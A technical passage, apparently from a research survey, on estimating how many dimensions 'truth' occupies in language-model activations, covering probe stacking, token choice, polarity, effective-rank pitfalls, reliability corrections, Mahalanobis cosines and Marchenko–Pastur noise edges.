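If we train one probe on each of K conditions and stack their weight vectors, the resulting matrix depends on the noise covariance as well as the differences between class means. With linear discriminant analysis, row k is Σₖ⁻¹δₖ, where Σₖ is the noise covariance in condition k and δₖ is the difference between class means. If all conditions share one covariance, the stack has the same rank as the contrast matrix, though not the same singular values. If the covariances differ, its rank can be higher or lower than that of the contrast matrix.

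For example, suppose that truth shifts the activations by (1, 0) in both condition A and condition B. The noise in each of the two coordinates has unit variance, and the correlation between them is 0.9 in A and zero in B. The probe weights are then proportional to (1, −0.9) in A and (1, 0) in B, so the contrast matrix has rank one and the stack of probe weights has rank two. If the shift in B is instead (1, −0.9), both probes have weights proportional to (1, −0.9), so the stack has rank one and the contrast matrix has rank two.

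The rank of a matrix of only a few probe directions is weak evidence of how many dimensions a feature occupies. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained multiclass probes with separate directions for "is true" and "is false", and report that the two directions form a matrix of rank two, but any two vectors do unless they are exactly parallel.

Another option is to take the leading singular direction of the paired differences in each condition and stack those, which avoids the covariances. Baharav, Nicol and colleagues (2025) compared decomposing before and after stacking mathematically in *Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?*. In their simplest case, K datasets of equal size contain the same direction with strength θ, hidden in random noise, and c is the number of rows per dataset divided by the number of coordinates. Decomposing each dataset before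 stacking fails completely if θ is below c^(1/4), whereas stacking first works down to (c/K)^(1/4), half that threshold for 16 datasets. The ranking can reverse when the datasets contain strongly misaligned directions, and a dimension count has to test whether they do.

Using the labels removes the threshold on signal strength below which the leading singular direction is uninformative. If every pair in one dataset shifts by the same vector and the labels fix its sign, the average difference has a squared cosine of θ²/(θ² + 1) with the true direction. The leading singular direction has a squared cosine of (θ⁴ − c)/(θ⁴ + θ²) when θ⁴ is above c. Here n is the number of pairs, c is the ratio of pairs to coordinates, and θ is √n times the length of the shift, with noise scaled so that each row of it has a length of about one. With as many pairs as coordinates and θ = 1, the singular direction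 is no better than a random one, while the average has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. Real activations have less uniform noise than this model, but the example shows how much information a method discards when it ignores the labels within pairs.

### Which token to read

If researchers read the activations at the word that differs between the members of a pair, D includes the difference between the two words along with any difference in truth. Vicidomini measured this effect in six small models, using factual statements from the CounterFact dataset. Each statement ended with the answer word, either with or without a period after it. Without the period, the last token is the answer itself. With it, both members of a pair end in the same token, so any difference between their activations there must come from earlier tokens.

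Vicidomini compared the held-out AUC of a full linear probe with that of the single leading direction of D. With the period, the probe's AUC was higher by 0.094 on average. Without the period, the average difference was 0.016, and it was zero in one model and negative in another. Truth then looked one-dimensional in every model, and Vicidomini attributes this to the answer token. Before the first layer, the answer words already gave an average AUC of 0.534, whereas identical periods give exactly 0.5. The leading directions found with and without the period were about 62 degrees apart (cosine 0.474).

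One independent author ran this experiment, on models of up to about three billion parameters and with a dataset designed for a different purpose. The gap is also an indirect measure of dimension, because the full probe uses a single direction too and may outperform only by cancelling correlated noise. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of token can change the apparent number of dimensions.

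Schouten and Bloem read Llama-2-7B's activations at both the answer and the period after it, and tested how well each principal component of the paired differences predicted truth. For statements about cities, the first component was 99% accurate at the answer. At the period, the first was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate. For number comparisons, the component that predicted truth changed from the first to the fourth. For Spanish translations and film reviews, it was the first at both positions. Reading at the period avoids the answer word, but it doesn't guarantee that truth will be the largest remaining difference. Marks and Tegmark also saw the final word affect raw activations, where statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false.

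Prompt wording can also change the direction a probe finds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with bare statements and with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two sets of probe directions were almost perpendicular. The two prompts ended in different tokens, a period and a colon, but the results were similar when both ended in a period. A contrast matrix built from one prompt wording could not show this difference.

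### How polarity can disappear or come first

Data with only affirmative statements can completely hide a dimension. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that adding a second singular direction did not improve on the first for affirmative pairs. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked negated statements almost entirely in the wrong order. Testing only on affirmative statements would have missed this failure.

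With pairs of both polarities, the leading direction of D instead aligned with the polarity direction that Vicidomini had computed separately using labels. Its cosine was 0.959 with that direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. The polarity direction here corresponds to x₂ in the made-up model, which is truth with its sign reversed for negated statements, and not to x₃, which is polarity itself.

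A short calculation explains why it can come first. Let t_A and t_N be the mean differences for affirmative and negated statements, and define g = (t_A + t_N)/2 and p = (t_A − t_N)/2, so that g is the general direction and p the polarity direction. Then

½(t_A t_Aᵀ + t_N t_Nᵀ) = ggᵀ + ppᵀ.

If t_A and t_N have equal length, g and p are perpendicular, and the longer of the two is the first component. The ratio of g's squared length to p's is (1 + cos φ) to (1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between t_A and t_N. Vicidomini measured cos φ = −0.415, which makes p's squared length about 2.4 times g's, so p is the first component. If the angle were acute, the general direction g would come first.

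This angle also changes from layer to layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axes for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and then aligned in later layers. The contrast dimension would therefore go from one to two and back to one. Poulis and colleagues found a similar progression in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and after that the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace of Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who analysed layer 12, reflects a transition within the model. A dimension count therefore applies to a particular layer.

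The polarity direction may represent something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association", as between Beijing and China, which accompanies truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Text likelihood follows the same pattern. It correlated positively with truth for their city statements, but the correlation was −0.63 for the negated versions. With only affirmative and negated statements, the contrast matrix would have rank two under any of these explanations.

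The choice of which differences to include also limits how many directions can be found. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each city statement, combining a correct or incorrect country with the presence or absence of "not", and included the differences between all six pairs of versions. They found three orthogonal directions, for the statement's truth, its truth without "not", and the presence of "not". Four averages have at most three independent differences, so the averages in this design could not have shown more than three directions. The directions are orthogonal because the method always returns orthogonal ones. Using only true-minus-false differences within each polarity would have left out the presence of "not" and reduced the maximum to two.

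### Crossing the label with everything else

A better design varies polarity, topic and type of lie separately, and includes both honest answers and lies in every combination. For example, an affirmative pair could contrast "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Italy", and a negated pair "Paris is not in Italy" with "Paris is not in France". Each country appears once in an honest answer and once in a lie, so its name does not predict the label across the dataset. The design would use the same facts for each type of lie, such as lies told while playing a dishonest character and lies told for a reward. If all the role-play lies were about geography and all the lies for a reward were about chemistry, a second direction could come from either the topic or the type of lie.

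Two polarities, eight topics and four types of lie make 64 conditions, so the contrast matrix has 64 rows. If polarity, topic and type of lie each add their own vector to a common difference, the rank is at most 1 + 1 + 7 + 3 = 12. If the rank exceeds 12 by more than noise explains, the factors interact, for instance because negation changes the representation of some types of lie but not others.

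Statements in all conditions should end in the same token and have similar lengths. Matching lengths is hard when tasks vary in difficulty. Poulis and colleagues used tasks ranging from single facts to counting and arithmetic, and the harder statements were also longer. At 60 pairs per condition, 64 conditions need 3,840 pairs, and splitting a fixed number of pairs among more conditions makes every row noisier. Some combinations may also be impossible. A model that falsely claims ignorance will usually say "I don't know", which is already negated, so a direction that appears only for this type of lie could reflect the negation.

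## Scree plots, effective rank and noisy probe directions

Deciding how many singular values stand out from noise is an old problem in factor analysis, which looks for the few unobserved factors behind many measurements, such as the skills behind students' test scores. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) reviews the standard rules for choosing the number of factors.

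These rules work on a list of eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_K. For a contrast matrix, the eigenvalues are the squared singular values. For K probes, they are the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the cosine between probes i and j. The diagonal entries of C are all one, so its eigenvalues sum to K.

### Rules for reading a spectrum

Raymond Cattell proposed the scree plot, named after the rubble at the foot of a cliff, in 1966. It shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst counts those before the elbow, where the curve flattens out. Dobriban calls this rule subjective and says the user's judgement may bias it. Some curves also have no natural elbow, and the apparent one moves when the axes are rescaled. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, a plot of the first 10 components bends most visibly near the third, and a plot of the first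 100 bends most visibly near the tenth.

Henry Kaiser's rule from 1960 keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above one. The eigenvalues of a correlation or cosine matrix average one, so these components account for more than an average share. But some eigenvalues exceed the average even in pure noise. Ten random directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates have eigenvalues between roughly 0.9 and 1.1, and the rule would keep about half of them.

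An explained-variance cut-off keeps the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_K) ≥ τ,

where τ is usually 0.9 or 0.95. Noise adds to the total in the denominator, so a noisier measurement of the same feature needs more components to reach the threshold.

Effective ranks replace the whole number with a continuous one. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The entropy-based effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where each pᵢ is one value's share of the spectrum's total. Some researchers compute the shares from singular values and others from eigenvalues. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both versions give m. Otherwise they measure how evenly the spectrum is spread, and noise can spread it just as a real feature can.

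### Ten noisy estimates of one direction

Suppose a concept occupies exactly one direction t, and researchers train ten probes to find it, each on a different small dataset. Each probe is a unit vector whose cosine with t is 0.447, and the rest of it is independent noise. In a space with thousands of coordinates, the noise parts of any two probes are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the probes is about 0.447 × 0.447 = 0.2.

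The cosine matrix then has ones on its diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and nine values of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The participation ratio is

10² / (2.8² + 9 × 0.8²) = 100 / 13.6 = 7.35,

although the concept has one dimension. The scree plot gives the right answer here, since it has one high point followed by a flat line. Kaiser's rule also gives one. A 90% cut-off keeps nine components.

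Collecting more probes makes the participation ratio worse. For K probes with pairwise cosine ρ, the ratio equals K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ²). With ρ = 0.2, it rises from 7.35 for ten probes to 20.2 for a hundred, and approaches 25 as K grows. The scree plot becomes clearer over the same range, because the first eigenvalue rises to 20.8 while the others stay at 0.8. The average of the probes also gets closer to t. With ten probes, its cosine with t is already 0.85, nearly twice that of any single probe.

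Someone who trained ten such probes and reported that truth has "about seven dimensions" would thus be describing the noise in the probes. On their own, low cosines between probes are no better evidence of separate directions.

### A second direction hidden by the first

The elbow can also suggest the wrong number of dimensions. Suppose five of ten conditions involve lies told in role-play and the other five involve lies told for a reward. A direction shared by all the probes makes up 92% of each probe's squared length. Another 3% is along a second direction, with a positive sign for role-play and a negative sign for rewards. The remaining 5% is noise.

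Probes for the same type of lie then have a cosine of 0.95, and probes for different types have a cosine of 0.89. The eigenvalues are 9.25, 0.35 and eight values of 0.05. On a plot ten centimetres high, the second point is about three millimetres above the flat part of the curve, so most readers would count one dimension. But the second eigenvalue is seven times as large as each of the eight smaller ones, and its component separates the two types of lie.

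| Rule | Ten noisy probes, one true direction | Strong first direction, two true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow on an ordinary plot | 1 | 1 |
| Eigenvalue above one | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of variance | 9 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 7.35 | 1.17 |
| Entropy, shares of eigenvalues | 8.80 | 1.49 |
| Entropy, shares of singular values | 9.76 | 5.04 |

No rule in the table is right in both cases. The choice of entropy formula can also matter a lot. In the last two rows, the same matrix has an effective rank of 1.49 under one formula and 5.04 under the other.

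Plotting the eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, or leaving out the first one, makes the second direction visible. But in real data the noise eigenvalues are not all equal, and a logarithmic plot magnifies the differences among them too. To tell a real direction from noise, the reader needs to know how large the biggest noise eigenvalue should be. The comparisons that Dobriban reviews favour parallel analysis, which estimates this from scrambled copies of the data.

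### The effective ranks in *The Trilemma of Truth*

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* uses effective rank to argue that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad worked with 16 open models and three datasets, which contain true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. They built the last group from invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". One probe separates true statements from all the others, and a second does the same for false statements. If the two probe directions were exact opposites, their cosine would be −1 and their effective rank would be one.

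The effective rank was 1.73 ± 0.012 for support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, and 1.93 ± 0.004 for sAwMIL, a new probe that first picks out the most informative tokens in each statement. Two unit vectors with cosine c have a cosine matrix with eigenvalues 1 + |c| and 1 − |c|, so each effective rank implies a size for the cosine. The answer depends on the formula:

| Formula | Cosine implied by 1.73 | Cosine implied by 1.93 |
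|---|---|---|
| Entropy, shares of singular values | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, shares of eigenvalues | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Participation ratio | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Effective rank is more commonly defined using shares of singular values. But an online summary of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* lists cosines of about −0.5 and −0.3, which fit the definition that uses eigenvalues. Under either definition, an effective rank of 1.93 sounds close to two full dimensions, even though the probes point in partly opposite directions.

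Estimation noise could account for some of the gap. If the true directions were exact opposites, and each probe had a cosine of a with its own target and independent noise, the observed cosine would be −a². A cosine of −0.53 would then require a = 0.73, and −0.27 would require a = 0.52. Probes trained on a few thousand statements in a space with thousands of coordinates could easily be that noisy. The small margins of error do not rule this out, because similar noise in every pair of probes would shift all the effective ranks the same way. But the two probes share their training statements, so some of the noise in one reappears with the opposite sign in the other, which keeps the cosine closer to −1 than independent noise would.

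The third class offers a simpler explanation. If the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average "neither" statement at (0, 1.73), all three are equally far apart. The difference between the true average and the midpoint of the other two is (1.5, −0.87), and for false statements it is (−1.5, −0.87). The cosine between these differences is −0.5, which gives an effective rank of 1.75 when computed from eigenvalues. This is close to the reported 1.73, even though the example has no noise and truth and falsehood lie on a single axis, with "neither" off to the side.

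Training sAwMIL can add another component that both probes share. Its "everything else" includes tokens that come before a claim is complete, such as those in "The city of Riga is in", so both probes can learn to detect that a claim is complete. This would move their cosine further from −1.

The effective ranks are thus weak evidence that truth and falsehood occupy separate axes. There is better evidence, from the classification results, that "neither" statements need their own direction. For word definitions in the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, a single-direction probe that labelled statements with unusual scores as "neither" recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements, while the version of sAwMIL that combines three directions recognised almost all of them. But this third direction may partly respond to unfamiliar names. Probes for "neither" often performed well in early layers, which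 Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest may be especially sensitive to rare combinations of tokens.

### Nearly orthogonal probes from different tasks

The claim that truth has many directions often rests on cosines between probes trained on different tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic-regression probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The highest, above 0.7, was between TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of general-knowledge questions.

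Azizian and colleagues loosely describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The model's activations have 3,584 coordinates, and the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.017. A cosine of 0.3 is about 18 times that. In the ten-probe example, a cosine of 0.2 was compatible with a single shared direction.

Transfer between tasks is more direct evidence of a real difference. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's data, while those for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. Probes with higher cosine similarity also tended to transfer better, but the correlation was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

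Three further tests are harder to interpret:

- Sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, used largely different coordinates for different tasks. Most pairs overlapped by less than 15%. But when several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe may choose among them almost arbitrarily. The overlap between two sparse probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset would show how much of this to expect.
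- A probe restricted to combinations of the other six tasks' probes did worse than one trained on the target task. Noise alone could cause a shortfall. If six probes were noisy estimates of one direction with pairwise cosines of 0.2, their best combination would have a cosine of only 0.77 with it.
- Adding up the seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign of orthogonality, because overlapping directions would interfere. Only opposing directions would cancel, however. The sum of several parallel probes points the same way as each of them.

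The sum and the jointly trained probe each use a single direction, and both performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. One direction can therefore work fairly well for all seven tasks, even if each task's best direction is different.

### Correcting for unreliable probes

To find out how much noise has lowered a cosine, researchers can measure how well each probe agrees with itself. They split the examples for task A into two halves, train a probe on each half, and compute the cosine r_A between the two. They do the same for task B to get r_B. They then average the cosines between the half-data probes for A and those for B to get c_AB. The corrected cosine is

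c_AB / √(r_A r_B).

The formula follows from the same reasoning as the ten-probe example. If a probe for task A has cosine a with its true direction t_A, two independent probes for A have cosine a² with each other. If b is the corresponding value for task B, a probe for A and one for B have cosine ab × cos(t_A, t_B). Dividing by √(a²b²) leaves cos(t_A, t_B). Psychologists use the same correction, introduced by Charles Spearman, for correlations between unreliable tests.

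Suppose the probes for two tasks have a measured cosine of 0.3 and split-half reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The corrected cosine is 0.3 / √0.2 = 0.67, so the estimated angle falls from 73 degrees to 48. In the ten-probe example, every corrected cosine is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so the participation ratio of the corrected matrix is 1. Azizian and colleagues averaged their cosines over five runs, which makes the averages steadier but doesn't show how closely two probes trained on separate halves of a task would agree.

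All the probes have to be trained on the same amount of data. Computing r_A from half-data probes and c_AB from full-data probes would overcorrect, because the full-data probes contain less noise. Matched true and false statements should stay in the same half, since splitting a pair would put nearly identical text in both halves. If reliabilities are very low, small errors in them change the result a lot, and corrected cosines can exceed one.

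The correction removes only errors that differ between the halves. In the earlier example of two conditions with the same class-mean difference but different noise correlations, the best probes were 42 degrees apart, and neither more data nor the correction would reduce that angle. The correction also doesn't stop the participation ratio from undercounting weak directions. In the example with two types of lie, replacing the 1s on the diagonal with the reliability of 0.95 removes the noise and leaves eigenvalues of 9.2 and 0.3. The participation ratio is then 1.07, although two directions remain.

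*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses a reliability correction when comparing truth axes across 14 models. The models have different activation spaces, so their axes cannot be compared directly. Vicidomini instead compared the pattern of 528 cosines among each model's axes for 33 categories of fact. After correction for each model's measured reliability, the agreement averaged 0.798 over the 91 pairs of models. This indicates that the differences between categories are largely systematic, since independent noise would not produce the same pattern in different models.

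### Weighting the cosine by the data

Probe weights can also differ along directions in which the activations barely vary. The weight on such a direction can take almost any value without changing the probe's predictions, but it still counts in full toward the plain cosine between probes.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore compared probes using a Mahalanobis cosine:

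cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of all the test activations. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, and the probe weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes nearly contradict each other. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both outputs depend mainly on the first coordinate.

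Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for several kinds of truth and lying, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The variation in their data was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The Mahalanobis cosine between probes predicted cross-domain AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. In simulations with five types of data distribution, R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain cosine.

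This is strong evidence that probes with low plain cosines can still behave alike. The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it may seem, because the Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Each domain's own probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on that domain, so another probe whose scores closely track its scores must also separate true from false well.

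Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59, which Ying and colleagues plausibly attribute to the use of the plain cosine. But the models, tasks or probes probably matter too, because the plain cosine explained 56% of the variation in Ying and colleagues' own experiment and 35% in the earlier one.

The Mahalanobis cosine depends on the test statements, which is a drawback when counting dimensions. In the made-up model of affirmative and negated statements, x₁ carries truth and x₂ carries truth with its sign reversed for negated statements. With unit noise and equally many true and false statements, probes that read x₁ and x₂ have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.5 on affirmative statements, −0.5 on negated ones and zero on an equal mixture. Their plain cosine is zero throughout. The matrix of Mahalanobis cosines therefore has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 for affirmative statements but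 two equal eigenvalues for the mixture, although the model and the probes are the same in both cases.

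## What spectrum noise alone would produce

Pure noise can produce a spectrum that seems to have one dominant dimension. In *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, Johnstone (2001) drew a 10 × 10 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, all with variance one. The eigenvalues of its sample covariance began 3.07, 1.40, 1.12 and ended at 0.003, and someone could easily see an elbow in the scree plot after the first. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large random matrices, predicts how far noise spreads a spectrum and therefore where the noise edge should be.

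### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Let D be a matrix of paired differences with n rows and d coordinates. Suppose first that it contains only noise, so that its entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². With unlimited data, every eigenvalue of DᵀD/n would equal σ². Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 what happens instead when n and d are both large and have a fixed ratio γ = d/n. The nonzero eigenvalues spread out between

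a = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

and the share of all d eigenvalues near a value x is proportional to √((b − x)(x − a))/x. If γ is above one, the remaining d − n eigenvalues are zero. The upper limit b is the noise edge. Collecting more data narrows the spread only if n grows faster than d.

For 500 paired differences in 4,096 coordinates with unit noise variance, γ = 4,096/500 = 8.19 and √γ = 2.86, so the 500 nonzero eigenvalues lie between 3.5 and 14.9. The leading component seems to have about fifteen times the variance of any single coordinate, although the data are pure noise.

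Johnstone describes a version of the scree plot, proposed by Kenneth Wachter in 1976, that plots the observed eigenvalues against those this law predicts for unit variance. Isotropic noise, which has the same variance σ² in every direction, gives a straight line with slope σ². Points above the right-hand end of the line are candidates for real directions, and a curve along the whole plot means the law does not fit the data.

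### When a real direction rises above the noise

Johnstone also introduced the spiked covariance model, which adds a few real directions to isotropic noise. With one such direction, the covariance is σ²I + s·vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector and s is the extra variance along it. The same formulas apply, with s = ‖m‖², if every paired difference contains the same shift m and D is not centred. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) works out this case.

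Whether the direction shows up in the spectrum depends on a threshold:

- If s is above σ²√γ, the leading eigenvalue is close to (σ² + s)(1 + γσ²/s), which is above the noise edge.
- If s is at or below σ²√γ, the leading eigenvalue stays at the noise edge. As Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, point out, it then carries no information about s.

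Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this transition for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as coordinates (*Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, 2005). Baik and Silverstein proved that the threshold also holds for real data, for non-Gaussian entries with a finite fourth moment, and for any ratio of coordinates to samples (*Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, 2004). In one of their simulations, with 2,000 coordinates and 1,000 samples built from random values of +1 and −1, the formula predicted leading eigenvalues of 6.67 and 6, and the observed values were 6.73 and 6.01.

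In the 500-pair example, the threshold for s is 2.86. A shift of length 3 has s = 9 and produces an eigenvalue of (1 + 9)(1 + 8.19/9) = 19.1, well above the noise edge of 14.9. This eigenvalue overstates the variance along the shift's direction, which is 10.

The estimated direction is also inaccurate. With unit noise variance, its squared cosine with v is

(s² − γ)/(s² + γs) = (81 − 8.19)/(81 + 73.7) = 0.47,

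so the cosine is 0.69 and the angle is 47 degrees. Estimates from two separate sets of 500 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.47 with each other, although both sets contain the same direction. As *A Guide for Sparse PCA* notes, the leading eigenvector converges to the true direction only if d/n goes to zero.

A direction of strength s = 2 is below the threshold, so it has no visible effect on the largest eigenvalues. It becomes visible when √(4,096/n) is less than 2, which requires more than 1,024 pairs. In general, a direction of strength s needs n > dσ⁴/s², so halving the strength quadruples the number of pairs needed.

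Geneticists encountered the same limit when looking for distinct populations in DNA data. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) reports that differences between two populations are essentially undetectable below a threshold and easy to detect slightly above it. In its simulations, a popular clustering program began to detect the populations at the same dataset size as principal component analysis did, which suggests that the limit is not specific to eigenvalue methods. *Genetic Classification of Populations Using Supervised Learning* notes that the conjectured limit presumably applies only to methods that do not use labels.

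### How much the noise edge varies

The largest noise eigenvalue is not exactly 14.9 in every dataset. Its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, named after Craig Tracy and Harold Widom, which has a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27. For unit noise variance and more coordinates than rows, Johnstone's approximation for the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD/n is μ + τW, where W has this distribution and

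μ = (√n + √(d − 1))²/n,

τ = (√n + √(d − 1)) · (1/√n + 1/√(d − 1))^(1/3) / n.

If n is larger than d, n and d swap places inside the brackets. For 500 pairs in 4,096 coordinates, μ = 14.91 and τ = 0.068. The 95th and 99th percentiles of W are 0.98 and 2.02, so the largest eigenvalue from noise alone stays below 14.98 in 95% of datasets and below 15.05 in 99%. The eigenvalue of 19.1 is about 60τ above the edge. Johnstone found the upper percentiles reasonably accurate even for 5 × 5 matrices.

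To count several directions, an analyst tests the eigenvalues in order. Johnstone proves that if r real directions are present, the next eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the largest one from pure noise in d − r coordinates. Comparing it with that noise distribution is therefore conservative, so the analyst accepts a false extra direction less often than the test's stated error rate.

### How small samples make a feature look one-dimensional

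Suppose 500 pairs come from ten conditions of 50 pairs each. In five conditions, truth shifts the activations by m + p, and in the other five by m − p, where m and p are perpendicular, ‖m‖² = 9 and ‖p‖² = 2. The contrast dimension is two. The spectrum of D contains one direction of strength 9 and another of strength 2, and the sample size determines how many of them an analyst can detect.

| Pairs | Noise edge | First direction appears at | Its cosine with the truth | Second direction appears at | Its cosine with the truth |
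|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 0.69 | hidden | about 0 |
| 1,024 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 0.81 | at the edge | about 0 |
| 2,000 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 0.89 | 6.1 | 0.49 |
| 4,000 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 0.94 | 4.5 | 0.70 |

With 500 pairs, even a perfectly calibrated test returns one dimension. Small samples tend to produce single-direction findings because the weaker directions can't be detected in them. The spectrum of D therefore gives only the number of directions stronger than σ²√(d/n), and a study that reports this count should also report the threshold.

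Averaging the pairs within each condition reveals the second direction without any new data. Each of the ten rows of the contrast matrix M is the average of 50 differences, so its noise variance is 1/50 instead of 1. With this variance and the new ratio of 4,096/10, the same formulas give a noise edge of 9.0 for MᵀM/10. The first direction appears at 17.2 and the second at 10.3. These values are approximate because the theory assumes large matrices and M has only ten rows, but the Tracy–Widom correction raises the 95% limit only to about 9.1.

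With K conditions of q pairs each, the smallest detectable strength in the contrast matrix is (σ²/q)√(d/K). This is √q times lower than the threshold for the individual differences. In the example, the threshold falls from 2.86 to 0.40.

### Why activations break the isotropic law

Johnstone applied the test to 162 recordings of a speech sound, each measured at 256 frequencies. Three large eigenvalues stood out on the scree plot. But the fourth, at 3,447, also exceeded the 99% noise limit of 1,768, and by the same argument so did the fifth through twelfth. Johnstone concluded that the data departed from equal variances, which is all the test can establish. Nine extra features could cause this, but so could noise that is louder at some frequencies. Language-model activations raise the same problem in at least three ways.

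First, most of their variance lies along a small fraction of the available directions, as in the data of Ying and colleagues. In an extreme version of the 500-pair example, 100 of the 4,096 coordinates share all the noise equally. If the variance averages one across all coordinates, it is about 41 in each noisy one. The analyst estimates σ² = 1 from the average and uses an edge of 14.9. But the noise behaves like 500 samples in 100 coordinates, and its eigenvalues run from 12.5 to 85.8, so the test would accept nearly all of the hundred noise components as real.

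Second, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest. If one coordinate has a variance of 30 and the others have a variance of 1, the leading eigenvalue is about 38, whether or not that coordinate is related to the label. A single unusual pair can also inflate the leading eigenvalue of DᵀD/n, which is at least the squared length of any one row divided by n. In the example, a typical row has a squared length of about 4,096, so one pair whose difference is twice as long as usual produces an eigenvalue of at least 32.8, above the 19.1 of the real direction.

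Third, tokens from the same text are not independent. Suppose a researcher takes 20 tokens from each of 500 noise-only differences and treats them as 10,000 samples. The formula then gives an edge of 2.7. If the 20 tokens were identical, the eigenvalues would be the same as for 500 samples, from 3.5 to 14.9, so all 500 would exceed 2.7. Real tokens are only partly dependent, so the correct edge lies between 2.7 and 14.9. Patterson and colleagues faced this problem with neighbouring genetic markers and replaced the number of markers with a smaller effective number estimated from the eigenvalues. In probing, it is safer to use one row per text, or to average each text's tokens first.

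*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the isotropic model for language-model activations to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but unsupported answers. As a model writes, the system stacks the activations of the most recent tokens, computes their spectrum, and measures its distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network then classifies the sequence of these distances and other spectral statistics.

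Ettori and colleagues argue that the law applies because layer normalisation centres and rescales activations throughout the model, and because training leaves the coordinates only weakly correlated. But layer normalisation rescales each activation vector as a whole, so it does not equalise the variances of coordinates across tokens or remove correlations between them. If every activation were either v or −v for some fixed vector v, normalisation could leave them unchanged, and their covariance would still have rank one. The stacked tokens are also consecutive, so they are not independent samples.

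*EigenTrack* also misstates the detection threshold. It requires the extra variance s to exceed σ²(1 + √γ), but s only has to exceed σ²√γ. It then treats its own condition as equivalent to the population eigenvalue σ² + s exceeding σ²(1 + √γ)², which is the noise edge for sample eigenvalues. In the 500-pair example, that edge is 14.9. The direction with s = 9 has a population eigenvalue of 10 and would fail this cut-off, even though its sample eigenvalue of 19.1 is clearly above the noise edge.

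These problems affect detection less than counting. The detector reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 for hallucinations, but this is not evidence that the noise in activations is isotropic, because its classifier learned from labelled examples and distance from a poorly fitting reference can still be a useful feature. A second system in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) depends more directly on the edge, because it compresses networks by keeping the directions whose eigenvalues stand out from the noise. Unlike a dimension count, that choice can be checked against the compressed network's accuracy.

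### Whitening the noise

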